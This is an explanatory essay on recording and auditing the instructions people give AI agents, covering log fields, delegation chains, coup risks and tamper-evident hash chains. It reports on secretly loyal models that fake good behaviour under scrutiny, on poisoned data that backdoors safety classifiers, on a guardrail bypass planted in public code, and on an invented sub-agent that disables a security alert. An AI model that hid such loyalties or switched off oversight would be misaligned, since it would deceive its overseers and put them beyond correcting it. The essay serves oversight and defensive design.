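# Logging and auditing the instructions people give to frontier AI systems

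## What is an instruction log, and what does it record?

An instruction log records the instructions that people give to an AI system, along with who gave each one, when, with what authority and with what result. It is meant to let others hold those people to account. Such logs become more necessary as AI systems become able to do more. Frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, increasingly work as agents that send emails, edit files, change security settings and hand parts of a job to other agents. When managers gave such work to human staff, there were memos and witnesses to consult afterwards, but an AI agent leaves only what somebody set it up to record.

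### Principals and their instructions

An AI system's principals are the people and bodies whose instructions its developer built it to follow. A principal may be a user, a company executive or a government official. AI companies use the word in much the same sense. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, names three principals: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the users of those products.

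OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which covers the models behind ChatGPT, sorts instructions into levels of authority. Root rules have the highest authority, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next are system messages from OpenAI, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which a user can override implicitly. For example, asking for an answer in the voice of a pirate is enough to lift the default against swearing. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority.

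Both documents rank roles, but accountability requires identifying the person who gave an instruction. The label "system" shows that a message came from OpenAI, but not which employee wrote it. The application around the model attaches that label, and OpenAI notes that a model accessed through its API cannot detect whether there is an end user separate from the developer. An instruction log therefore has to get the principal's identity from a source outside the conversation, such as a log-in, a staff directory or a signature.

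### Logging, monitoring, audit and disclosure

Logging means keeping a record of the instructions. Monitoring means watching the system as it works, so that somebody can step in. Auditing means checking the log against a standard, and is done by someone other than the person who gave the instructions. Disclosure means telling outsiders what the log or the audit contained. A company can do one of these and neglect the others, though people often confuse them. For example, it might store every message for years without anyone reading them, or block forbidden requests in real time and keep no record.

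In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That seems right, though an auditable system isn't necessarily accountable. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) set a stricter standard for accountability, which requires identifiable people, a body that can question them and the possibility of consequences, all supported by records. By that standard, even a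 perfect log would not create accountability in a company where nobody may question the chief executive.

An instruction log is a record for checking the people who direct an AI system. It helps reviewers judge whether a person should have made a request, even if the AI did exactly what was asked. Most technical proposals are for checking the AI instead. They address the risk that an agent will delete the wrong file, obey a command that an attacker hid in a web page, or exceed its permissions, and they use the human's request as the fixed standard for judging the agent. Both kinds of checking need much the same data, so designs for checking agents still supply most of the detail on what to record.

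### The fields of an entry

A useful entry holds:

- the verified identity of the person who gave the instruction, and the role in which that person acted
- the exact text of the instruction
- the version of the model that received it
- the standing instructions in force at that moment, meaning those that shape many sessions at once
- the permissions that the person and each agent held
- the tool calls that followed, with their arguments (a tool call is a model's request to another program, for instance to send an email)
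- the result
- the time of each step

Where one agent passes work to another, each entry also needs a pointer to the entry that prompted it.

Published lists of what to log mostly agree, but they differ over the model's reasoning. After a conference Singapore organised in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries issued guidance on managing agents. Under its auditability requirement, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. The guidance recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected, and give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. It also recommends that companies that deploy agents protect the logs against tampering.

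*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning and keeps only the action the model proposed. That omission could greatly hinder an investigation of the agent. It would hinder an investigation of the principal less, because the order and the authority behind it lie outside the model's reasoning, although a record of the reasoning may still show how the agent understood a vague request.

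A field in a log can be useless if it leaves out a small detail. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, drafted rules for identifying agents and authorising what they do. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft and then replaced it with its own version. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined the seven audit fields that the newer version sets as a minimum. They include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email, so a log could meet the minimum without showing whom the agent wrote to.

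It also matters who writes each field. Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The statement can be checked against the logs of the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through. For one email, all three logs agree. The server's log shows that a user, Alvarez, approved the recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the message four seconds later. For the next email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under Alvarez's account, but the server's log contains no permission covering the message. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the firm's statement, because a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not an authorisation. A third email has no identifier linking it to a permission, and the firm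 has lost the server's log for that hour, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Even complete records would not show what Alvarez understood or intended.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the log can't show whether anyone broke the rule, no matter how many events it records. Whoever chooses the fields therefore decides in advance which questions an auditor will be able to answer.

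Not every reader needs every field. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes separate views of one record. Auditors would see model versions, the scope of credentials and any overrides. A person affected by an action would see only that action, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy.

### Why standing instructions belong in the log

Some of the instructions with the widest reach never appear in a user's chat. These standing instructions may be system prompts (text that a model receives before the user's first message), published specifications of how a model should behave, or changes to a model's training data. One edit can change the answers a product gives everyone, as edits to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok did in 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about system or developer messages in their conversations, and that developers may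 not know about the system messages OpenAI inserts.

Behaviour specifications influence models less directly, through training, and they change over time. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a document that the company trains its models toward and keeps revising. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision on 18 August 2026 that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false premises. If a log entry cites the specification without its version, the reader has to guess which text applied.

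Publication does not cover every instruction either. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic may use some narrower guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them broadly, and they expect most of these to be mundane. OpenAI says it has committed never to deliberately use system messages in its own products to compromise objectivity. To check either statement, an outsider would need a record of the instructions and of who approved them.

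Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail largely for this layer. They define it as a chronological, tamper-evident record of events and decisions in the life of a language model. Tamper-evident means that later changes to the record can be detected. In one of their scenarios, a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable loan. Months later, the bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was running, which prompt template was active, who approved the deployment and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

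The design has layers for capturing, storing and using the record. Small programs called emitters capture events from the training software, the deployment pipeline and the running service. The store appends each event to a file and links it to the previous event with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. An auditor uses query tools to verify the file and retrieve records such as every change to one deployment between two dates. Every event has the same core fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

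Human decisions have their own event types: approvals, waivers of a normal control for a limited time or scope, and attestations, such as a statement that a dataset's licences are in order. Each entry names the person who made the decision and gives their reasons. An organisation can also require an approval before any deployment, so that a deployment without one stands out.

This treatment of decisions suits instruction logs well because it records an edit to a system prompt as an event attributed to a named person. The evidence for the design is more limited. Ojewale and colleagues built an open-source Python library, which shows that the recording is feasible, but they leave how auditors and developers would use it to future research. For everyday traffic, the library stores hashes of requests and responses, with at most a short preview. Someone who still has a message can use its hash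 to confirm that it is the original, but nobody can recover the message from the hash. This protects privacy, but it also means that a log using only this design would identify the system prompt in force without preserving the wording of the user's request.

### An order passed down a chain of agents

An invented case shows how the fields work together. The chief operating officer of an AI company asks an agent to clean up access permissions on the server that holds the company's models. The lead agent divides the job among three sub-agents. Three weeks later a security engineer finds that the alert for bulk copying of model files has been off since that morning. The relevant part of a full log might look like this:

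| Entry | Parent | Time | From | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Tue 18:40 | Chief operating officer | System prompt, version 12, adds: "Treat open warnings as part of any clean-up." | Applies to all later sessions |
| 2 | none | Wed 09:02 | Chief operating officer | "Clean up the access permissions on the model server." (Version 12 in force) | Lead agent starts work |
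| 3 | 2 | Wed 09:04 | Lead agent | "List accounts with no log-in for 90 days." | Sub-agent A lists 41 accounts |
| 4 | 2 | Wed 09:07 | Lead agent | "Remove access for these accounts." | Sub-agent B removes 41 accounts |
| 5 | 2 | Wed 09:11 | Lead agent | "Clear the remaining warnings." | Sub-agent C disables the bulk-copy alert |

An investigator starts at entry 5 and follows its parent to entry 2, which records the officer's request and shows that version 12 of the system prompt was in force. Entry 1 shows that the officer had written the new sentence in that version the evening before. This does not prove that the officer meant to blind the security team, but it gives the investigator reason to question the officer as well as the engineers who maintain the agent. Taken alone, the request looks harmless, and the obvious conclusion would be that the agent overreached. OpenAI uses nearly the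 same mishap to illustrate a misunderstood task, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files.

Without the parent pointers, the trail stops at sub-agent C. Each further delegation separates the final action from the person who authorised the work. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for tracking human authority across agents, addresses this by having every agent in the chain add a signed record of its own step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simpler method, a field in each record that identifies the calling task. The officer's case depends largely on whether a decision was delegated or autonomous. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, warns against workflows that reduce the sub-agents' work to "the agent decided X", because a reader can then no longer tell which kind of decision it was.

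Leaving out any of the other fields causes a different problem. Without a verified identity, entries 1 and 2 identify only an account, and the officer can say that an assistant also had the password. If the log replaced the exact text with a summary such as "access maintenance", the same summary could describe both the innocent request and the edit to the prompt. If the log omits the version of the system prompt, nobody can use it to connect Tuesday's edit to Wednesday's work, and without times nobody can show that the edit came first.

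Permissions need more care because they change. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) represents the principal behind a delegated action as a sequence of links. Each link is a tuple (p, K, t, τ), where p is an identity, K is the set of permissions it held when it passed the task on, t is the time of that delegation, and τ is the period for which the delegation remains valid. If the company cut back the officer's rights a week after the event, an investigator who consulted only the current list would conclude that the officer could never have ordered the change. *SARC* defines the authority of a chain as the intersection of its members' permissions. If K₀ belongs to the officer, K₁ to the lead agent and K₂ to sub-agent C, then C may do only what lies in K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂. If K₀ lacks the right to disable alerts, the company also has to explain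 a fault in its permission system.

An entry that reads "changed alert settings" doesn't identify which alert changed, and a record of what an agent proposed doesn't show what it did. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore stores the proposed action and the command that ran in separate fields. Recording the model version lets an investigator later give that version the same request, with and without the officer's added sentence, and see whether it disables the alert only when the sentence is included.

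Recording all this for every action takes storage and slows the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists selective capture as one possible remedy, which means keeping full records of high-risk actions and summaries of the rest. The officer's request would probably have counted as routine. When agents from several companies take part, someone also has to keep their records consistent. The guidance from the Singapore conference assigns that job to whoever operates the software that hands out the tasks, which in the example is the officer's own company.

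### What existing agent systems can record

Nian and colleagues offer three sets of measurements on how far agent systems are from keeping such records and what it would take for them to do so. All three rely on tools that members of the group built, and the group has not yet combined them in a complete audit of one deployed system.

The first tool scans code for security flaws. In six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings are indirect evidence of a problem with records, because security flaws can make logs unreliable. For example, if agents do not authenticate themselves to one another, a log cannot reliably show which of them made a request. The scan did not cover commercial systems, whose internal logs may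 be better.

The speed measurements are more relevant to whether logging is practical. Aegis sits between a model and its tools, checks each call against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99 percent of cases. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason not to keep a log. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. Its weakness as an instruction log is that it records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation above that agent. In the invented case, it would have recorded sub-agent C disabling the alert, but the investigator might not have been able to trace the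 instruction any further back.

The recovery experiments tested what an auditor can reconstruct after the logs are gone. Each agent chooses its words with a slight statistical bias that depends on a secret key, so an auditor with the right keys can estimate which agent wrote each part of the final text. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. In a test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was 21.5 to 24.5 percent, compared with at most 4.2 percent for other methods. This could help an auditor whose only evidence is a report that several agents wrote together. However, the method identifies only the agents, so the auditor would still need another record to learn who instructed them and in what words.

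## Why might recording instructions restrain the people who give them?

The case for recording who instructed an AI system begins with the fact that powerful people have needed others to carry out their orders. A ruler depends on soldiers and civil servants, and a chief executive on engineers, accountants and lawyers. Any of them can refuse an order or carry it out slowly, and can later describe it to a court or a journalist. Someone who wants to misuse a high position therefore has to find helpers who will cooperate and keep quiet.

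*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute on AI strategy, warns that advanced AI could end this dependence. In their account, people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and a leader who replaced staff with AI systems loyal to one person would escape it. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson adds that helpers constrain a leader even when none of them refuses. People dismantling a democracy from the inside can rarely do so openly, he says, because they have to give their supporters some justification to rally behind. AI systems that simply follow instructions would not need one.

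The argument for a log then runs as follows:

1. Leaders have needed subordinates, who can refuse, delay, testify or leak.
2. An obedient AI system can do the subordinates' work, but it will do none of those four things unless somebody has designed it to.
3. A leader who hands the work to such systems no longer has to deal with people who might have stopped it, or with people who would have known about it.
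4. A log outside the leader's control preserves much of what those people would have known, including who ordered what and when.
5. Someone who expects others to find out about an order is less likely to give one that they could not defend.

Inside AI companies, some of this replacement has already happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' disclosures about it, which are voluntary and use each company's own measures. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. The company estimated that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Staff see little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the research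 direction and decide whether to train or release a model. They also still give the orders, but an order that would once have passed through a team of engineers can now go straight to agents.

Logging does not stop or delay that order. To have such orders refused, Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and turn down requests to get round a company's security. A leader might avoid such a system by demanding a helpful-only model, one that the developer has trained to comply with requests, even harmful ones.

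A log is also more passive than a witness. An engineer troubled by an order can decide alone to call a regulator, but a log entry goes unnoticed until someone with access reads it. Forethought proposes to close part of this gap by configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. A log is better evidence in one respect, because it holds the exact words, which a witness may misremember or be too afraid to repeat.

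### What the proposals ask companies to log

Forethought asks AI developers to log how their own staff use AI and to review the logs for patterns across many sessions, taking each user's role and duties into account. Reviewers need this context because much of the work that could help a coup can also be legitimate. For example, researchers who study how to detect hidden loyalties need models that have them, and evaluators may need models without guardrails to test a system's most dangerous capabilities. One solution Forethought suggests is to allow such work by default, log it, and later compare each case with the official duties of the person who ordered it. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more people to sign off and get a closer review.

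Forethought would prefer developers to share their most powerful tools for strategy and persuasion widely, so that no small group has them to itself. If a developer withholds such a capability, Forethought proposes that it save the logs and transcripts of its use and share them with several trusted parties, such as the company's board, a large number of its employees, outside auditors and legislators from more than one party. If several parties held copies, no one of them could hide an embarrassing entry by refusing access to the log.

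Steven Adler (2025), in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, makes a broader and simpler proposal, that AI companies should at a minimum log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up on anything worrying. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from public materials that the companies were largely not monitoring their internal use. He expects that they will soon also need controls that can intervene while the AI is working. His concern is that an AI system might deceive its developers, for instance while writing the security code meant to contain it.

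Companies have since adopted part of this. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a practice in which AI monitors read transcripts of agents' actions after the fact and human reviewers judge what the monitors flag. The monitors and reviewers are looking for misaligned agents, such as one that sabotages its developer's work, so an agent that faithfully carried out an improper order could pass review. Companies may therefore already hold many of the records needed for a check on the people who instruct agents, without anyone examining those records for that purpose.

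Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call for tamper-proof logging to protect AI systems from secret or unauthorised changes. Their logs mostly cover the materials a developer uses to build a model, recording every change to the training data and every update to the filters that screen it. For each deployment, the log would also record who approved it, what testing took place and how the model was supposed to behave. They want several people to authorise such changes, and they suggest storing the logs so that entries cannot be edited once written. They write little about prompts, but they mention that an attacker could swap in a system prompt containing the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. They concede that many of these measures would slow researchers down, and that saving the full state of a model at each training step would probably take more storage than is practical.

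A company that followed all of this advice would have a fairly complete log of instructions, including the prompts from Adler's proposal and the standing instructions from Banerjee and Aarne's. But only the reviewers in Forethought's proposal would have to judge whether a person should have given an instruction.

### Can reviewers catch a plot by reading what people type?

In 2026, Dave Banerjee made a more direct argument for watching human messages. It concerns secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that someone deliberately puts into a model to advance one person's or group's interests. He expects an attacker to wait until AI systems can automate AI research, because a secretly loyal model could then train its successors to share the loyalty without further human help. He also thinks one researcher would probably need a great deal of AI assistance to create a loyalty that works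 as intended, stays hidden and survives later training. Making it survive may mean teaching the model to fake good behaviour whenever it suspects that someone is trying to remove the loyalty.

The attacker would therefore most naturally get access to a company's automated researcher and tell it what to do. According to Banerjee, these instructions are the only human input in the attack. The attacker has to write them in natural language or something close to it and make them specific enough to direct the work, and probably cannot easily disguise them. Defenders could then read what humans wrote to the AI researchers and set aside most of what those researchers produce, which people may soon be unable to follow. If investigators trace a loyalty to the person who planted it, the company can also dismiss that person and prosecutors can bring charges, whereas finding a model that became misaligned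 by accident may not keep the same fault out of its successor.

Banerjee also thinks the list of suspects is short. He counts about 25 high-priority people who might want a model to be secretly loyal to them, including senior officials in adversarial states, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. He offers these figures as a guide for testing models, since auditors can check whether a model favours a named person. They are less useful for deciding whose messages to read, because a foreign official is unlikely to log in to an American company's research system, and somebody else would type the instruction. The larger figure is more relevant for a log, and the messages of 2,000 people are still far less to read than the output of 30,000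 agents.

Tests of AI models can miss secret loyalties, which makes a record of someone ordering one look more valuable. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, argues, as Banerjee does, that a specific beneficiary gives defenders a starting point. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a test of this idea on secretly loyal models of three sizes, using only the models' answers. Auditors did better once they knew the beneficiary but still caught few of the loyalties. Searching the training data for poisoned samples worked well in those experiments, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that innocuous-looking data can also carry a trait into a model.

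Some attacks would leave no such record. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists foreign hackers and misaligned AI systems as possible attackers alongside company insiders. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher, Pliny the Liberator, planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on that text, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails. Pliny never had to instruct anything inside the company. The result was much cruder than a secret loyalty, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it unclear whether poisoning from outside could produce a sophisticated one. A skilled insider might also prepare the poisoned data on a private computer, with a different AI model. Banerjee's argument is therefore strongest for an insider who has authority but lacks the skill or the willing staff to do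 the work. Many executives fit that description, and the log is supposed to stand in for their human helpers.

### Requests that would look innocent in a log

Even if a harmful instruction is in the log, a reviewer has to recognise it, and an executive could make that harder by dividing the job among several agents. For example, the executive might ask one agent to write sample conversations in which an assistant defers to the company's founder. A week later, the executive might ask a second agent to add a folder of conversations to the next training run, and then ask a third to drop some tests that run slowly. Each request would look like ordinary work. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes the same problem with training data, where an attack split between early and late training may look harmless at each stage.

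Forethought's review across sessions is a reasonable way to catch an attacker who splits up the job, provided that the log connects everything one person asked for, including requests made through an assistant's account. It also helps to know people's duties, because an auditor of models has a reason to train one with a hidden loyalty and a finance director does not. This is less useful for a chief executive, whose duties can include almost anything. Splitting up the job also has a disadvantage for the attacker. Banerjee points out that attackers will often want to know whether the model acquired the loyalty, and each check would probably require another message.

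Vague requests are harder to deal with. Banerjee assumes that the instruction must be specific, but the better an AI system is at working out what people want, the less they have to spell out. Forethought discusses a version of this danger in systems that developers train to infer what the writers of a rule intended. A powerful system could act on intentions that no other reader could find in the text. The same could happen with a single request. Suppose an executive writes, "Make sure the next model appreciates who built this company." A human engineer would probably ask what that meant, and could later tell a court the answer.

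A developer could recover some of this by requiring agents to get an explicit instruction before any risky step, so that the log records both the question and the answer. Forethought's suggestion that models refuse sensitive research until several named people have approved it would have a similar effect. Without such a rule, investigators could only rerun the request on the same model version, which would show how the model interpreted the request but not what the executive meant.

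The third difficulty is that someone can abuse power using only lawful acts. Forethought notes that there is no sharp line between some misuse and legal activity such as lobbying, and that people look for software flaws both to repair them and to exploit them. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes how elected leaders have removed the checks on their own power by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists and changing the law. The process is gradual, and it is hard to say when it became a coup. If AI systems had drafted the bills and listed the candidates, even a complete and authentic log might contain no forbidden requests.

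When the requests are lawful, more evidence would not help reviewers, because they would lack a standard that applies to the acts taken together. Forethought proposes one for companies, under which AI should not help executives do anything that would undermine the board's or shareholders' ability to oversee them. It also notes that planting a secret loyalty in an AI system may not be illegal in itself, so it needs a separate prohibition. Of the three difficulties, better records help most with divided requests and least with lawful ones.

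### Deterrence, detection, proof and correction

A log may deter someone from giving an improper instruction, let others catch it in time, or help prove later that it was given. It can also help people correct honest mistakes. A log that works well for one of these purposes may work poorly for another, because they require different properties.

Deterrence depends mostly on what people believe. They must know that the log exists, expect it to include their instruction, and believe they cannot quietly remove that record. In Banerjee's view, deterrence also requires a credible chance of detection and a credible response, so someone who reads the log must have the power to act. Reviewers need not read every entry if nobody can predict which ones they will read. Even an imperfect log might have some effect. Forethought hopes that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act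 only if they had an easy chance, in which case safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined person could remove them. An imperfect log would do much less to deter a leader who had already decided to act and was willing to switch it off.

Early detection requires the readable text of instructions, not only hashes. Reviewers also need verified identities that link each person's sessions, and they need to work fast, because finding the original message no longer solves the problem once a secretly loyal model has trained its successor. Automated monitors are fast, but they can be attacked too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content, with so little loss of performance that testers could miss it. A company's leaders might therefore be able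 to corrupt a monitor that the company trains itself. Detection also conflicts with deterrence to some extent, because people who know exactly what reviewers look for can word their instructions to avoid it.

A log meant only for later proof can stay sealed for years, but it must survive, show any tampering, and record exact wording, times and identities well enough to withstand a hostile lawyer. Gaps must also be visible, or an accused person could claim that the missing entries would explain their actions. Banerjee and Aarne ask for a record of every change to training data for this purpose, so that investigators who later find a compromised model can trace where the poisoned data was introduced. Such proof is of little use, however, if the person it incriminates has taken control of the courts by then.

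Logs used to correct mistakes need the least protection and the most openness. A manager who gave a badly worded instruction, or whose agents misunderstood a good one, should be able to look up the instruction and its result. *The commercial case for monitoring every trajectory* describes how a company could search its archived transcripts for exposure to a security flaw that was unknown at the time. It also suggests comparing what executives do with the strategy they announced, since they may have drifted from it without noticing. People will be franker in such a log if they don't expect every entry to become evidence against them, so a company may want to separate routine reviews from investigations.

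These everyday uses could also protect the log from being removed. Forethought argues that leaders will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard if it places little burden on researchers. A log that staff consult every week should be even harder to justify removing, because an executive who wanted to switch it off would have to explain why to everyone who used it.

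## How can a log be built so that changes to it show?

An executive who would struggle to justify switching off a log might leave it running and quietly change one entry. Whoever administers the storage can overwrite a line in an ordinary log file, and the change need not leave any mark on the disk. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) compares digital records with a laboratory notebook, whose sewn and numbered pages make it hard to remove or insert anything without leaving signs.

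Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-proof. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a dishonest custodian from altering or destroying the records it holds, and aim instead to ensure that someone else can detect it.

### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. A company that publishes the hash of a memo today therefore can't pass off a different memo as the original next year. The hash also keeps the memo private, although an outsider could guess a very short text and check the guess against the hash unless the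 company added random characters before hashing it.

A hash chain links the entries of a log by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data end to end. Each value depends on its own entry and every entry before it.

A toy function that can be worked by hand shows the effect. It adds the alphabet positions of an entry's letters to the previous value, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. A log starts from 0 and contains four one-word instructions: LIST, COPY, TEST and STOP. The letters of LIST add up to 60, and 37 × 60 = 2,220, so the first value is 220. The letters of COPY add up to 59, and 37 × (220 + 59) = 10,323, so the second value is 323. Later, someone changes COPY to READ.

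| Entry | Original log | Value | Edited log | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LIST | 220 | LIST | 220 |
| 2 | COPY | 323 | READ | 176 |
| 3 | TEST | 319 | TEST | 880 |
| 4 | STOP | 393 | STOP | 150 |

Entries 3 and 4 are the same in both logs, but their values differ because the edit to entry 2 also changes the values that follow. The toy function would not stop a forger, since any anagram of COPY gives the same result, but SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind.

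If the editor changes the word and leaves the old values in place, an auditor will find that 323 doesn't follow from READ. But the editor can also recalculate the last three values, which takes a computer almost no time even for a long log. The edited log is then a valid chain, so an auditor who has seen nothing else has no reason to doubt it. Only someone who wrote down 393 before the edit can tell that the log has changed.

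The custodian therefore has to give outsiders the latest value at regular intervals, a practice engineers call anchoring. One value is enough each time because it depends on the whole log up to that point. Entries written since the last anchor can still be changed without detection, so frequent anchoring leaves less time for tampering.

### Publishing the latest value

Haber and Stornetta worked out much of this for a time-stamping service, which certifies when a customer's document existed. In their simplest version, a "digital safety-deposit box", the service keeps a dated copy of each document. The service could then read every document, and it could also collude with a customer to certify a false date. Customers can keep their documents private by sending only a hash. To guard against collusion, each new certificate includes data from the previous one, which usually belongs to a different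 customer.

The service cannot easily back-date a document, because other customers already hold the certificates that should contain the document's hash. It can't post-date one either, because it doesn't yet know which requests will come just before the later date. The remaining fraud is to invent a chain of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested printing a daily summary hash in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries would keep the newspaper on microfilm, and a forger would have to alter every copy. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the scheme since 1995, publishing its hashes in the *New York Times*.

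Bayer and colleagues also describe a company that chains its own accounting records and sends the final value for each period to a service run by outside parties. An AI company could do the same with its log of instructions, perhaps sending a value every minute. The outside parties would hold only 32-byte values and learn nothing about what the instructions were.

An instruction log may have to serve as evidence in court decades later, and the hash function that protects it can be broken in that time. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the example of SHA-1, a reasonable choice in 1995 that researchers broke in 2017 by producing two messages with the same hash. Bayer and colleagues show how to renew a time-stamp before the old function is broken, by applying a newer method to the record and its old certificate together. Renewing the certificate alone would not be enough,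 because a forger who could produce collisions might substitute another record that matches it.

### Forward integrity

Between anchors, a log can still have some protection against an intruder. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined forward integrity, the property that if someone breaks into a logging machine, any change they make to what it recorded before the break-in can be detected.

In a simple version, the machine starts with a secret key K₀, and an auditor keeps a copy elsewhere. The machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for each entry. At the end of each period, say a day, it uses a hash function H to derive the next key, Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in on Thursday finds only Thursday's key. The intruder cannot feasibly reverse the hash to get Wednesday's key, and so cannot forge codes for Wednesday's entries. The auditor can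 derive every later key from K₀ and check every code.

This suits a company that expects attacks from outside, but it protects much less against the company's own leaders, because it assumes that the machine was trustworthy until the break-in. A custodian who planned to cheat from the beginning could keep a copy of K₀ and later forge any entry. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the logger is untrustworthy from the start, which is the better assumption for a log meant to check a chief executive. They require the logger to keep proving that it has behaved correctly.

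### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to audit because an auditor who checks an old entry against the latest anchored value has to work through every link between them. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events, whereas their own prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

The saving comes from a Merkle tree, a structure in which hashes are combined in pairs until one remains. The final hash is called the root. For eight entries, the tree looks like this:

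```
                root
             /        \
      T1234               T5678
     /     \             /     \
  T12       T34       T56       T78
 /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
T1  T2    T3  T4    T5  T6    T7  T8
```

In a hash tree of eight entries, T1 is the hash of entry 1, T12 is H(T1 ‖ T2), and so on up to the root, H(T1234 ‖ T5678). Changing any entry changes every hash from that entry up to and including the root, so an outsider who holds the root has a commitment to all eight entries.

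An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the text of entry 3 and a root that the custodian published earlier. The custodian supplies three hashes: T4, T12 and T5678. The auditor then:

1. hashes entry 3 to get T3
2. combines T3 with T4 to get T34
3. combines T12 with T34 to get T1234
4. combines T1234 with T5678 and compares the result with the published root

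If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the custodian published that root. The auditor can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

A consistency proof shows that today's log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose the log had six entries last week, when its root was H(T1234 ‖ T56). The custodian supplies T1234, T56 and T78. The auditor rebuilds last week's root from the first two, then combines T56 with T78 to get T5678, combines that with T1234, and checks the result against today's root. Both calculations use the same T1234 and T56, so the first six entries must be the same in both logs unless someone has found a hash collision.

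Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of a billion entries needs about log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs, gives an upper limit for consistency proofs that is one hash higher, or 992 bytes.

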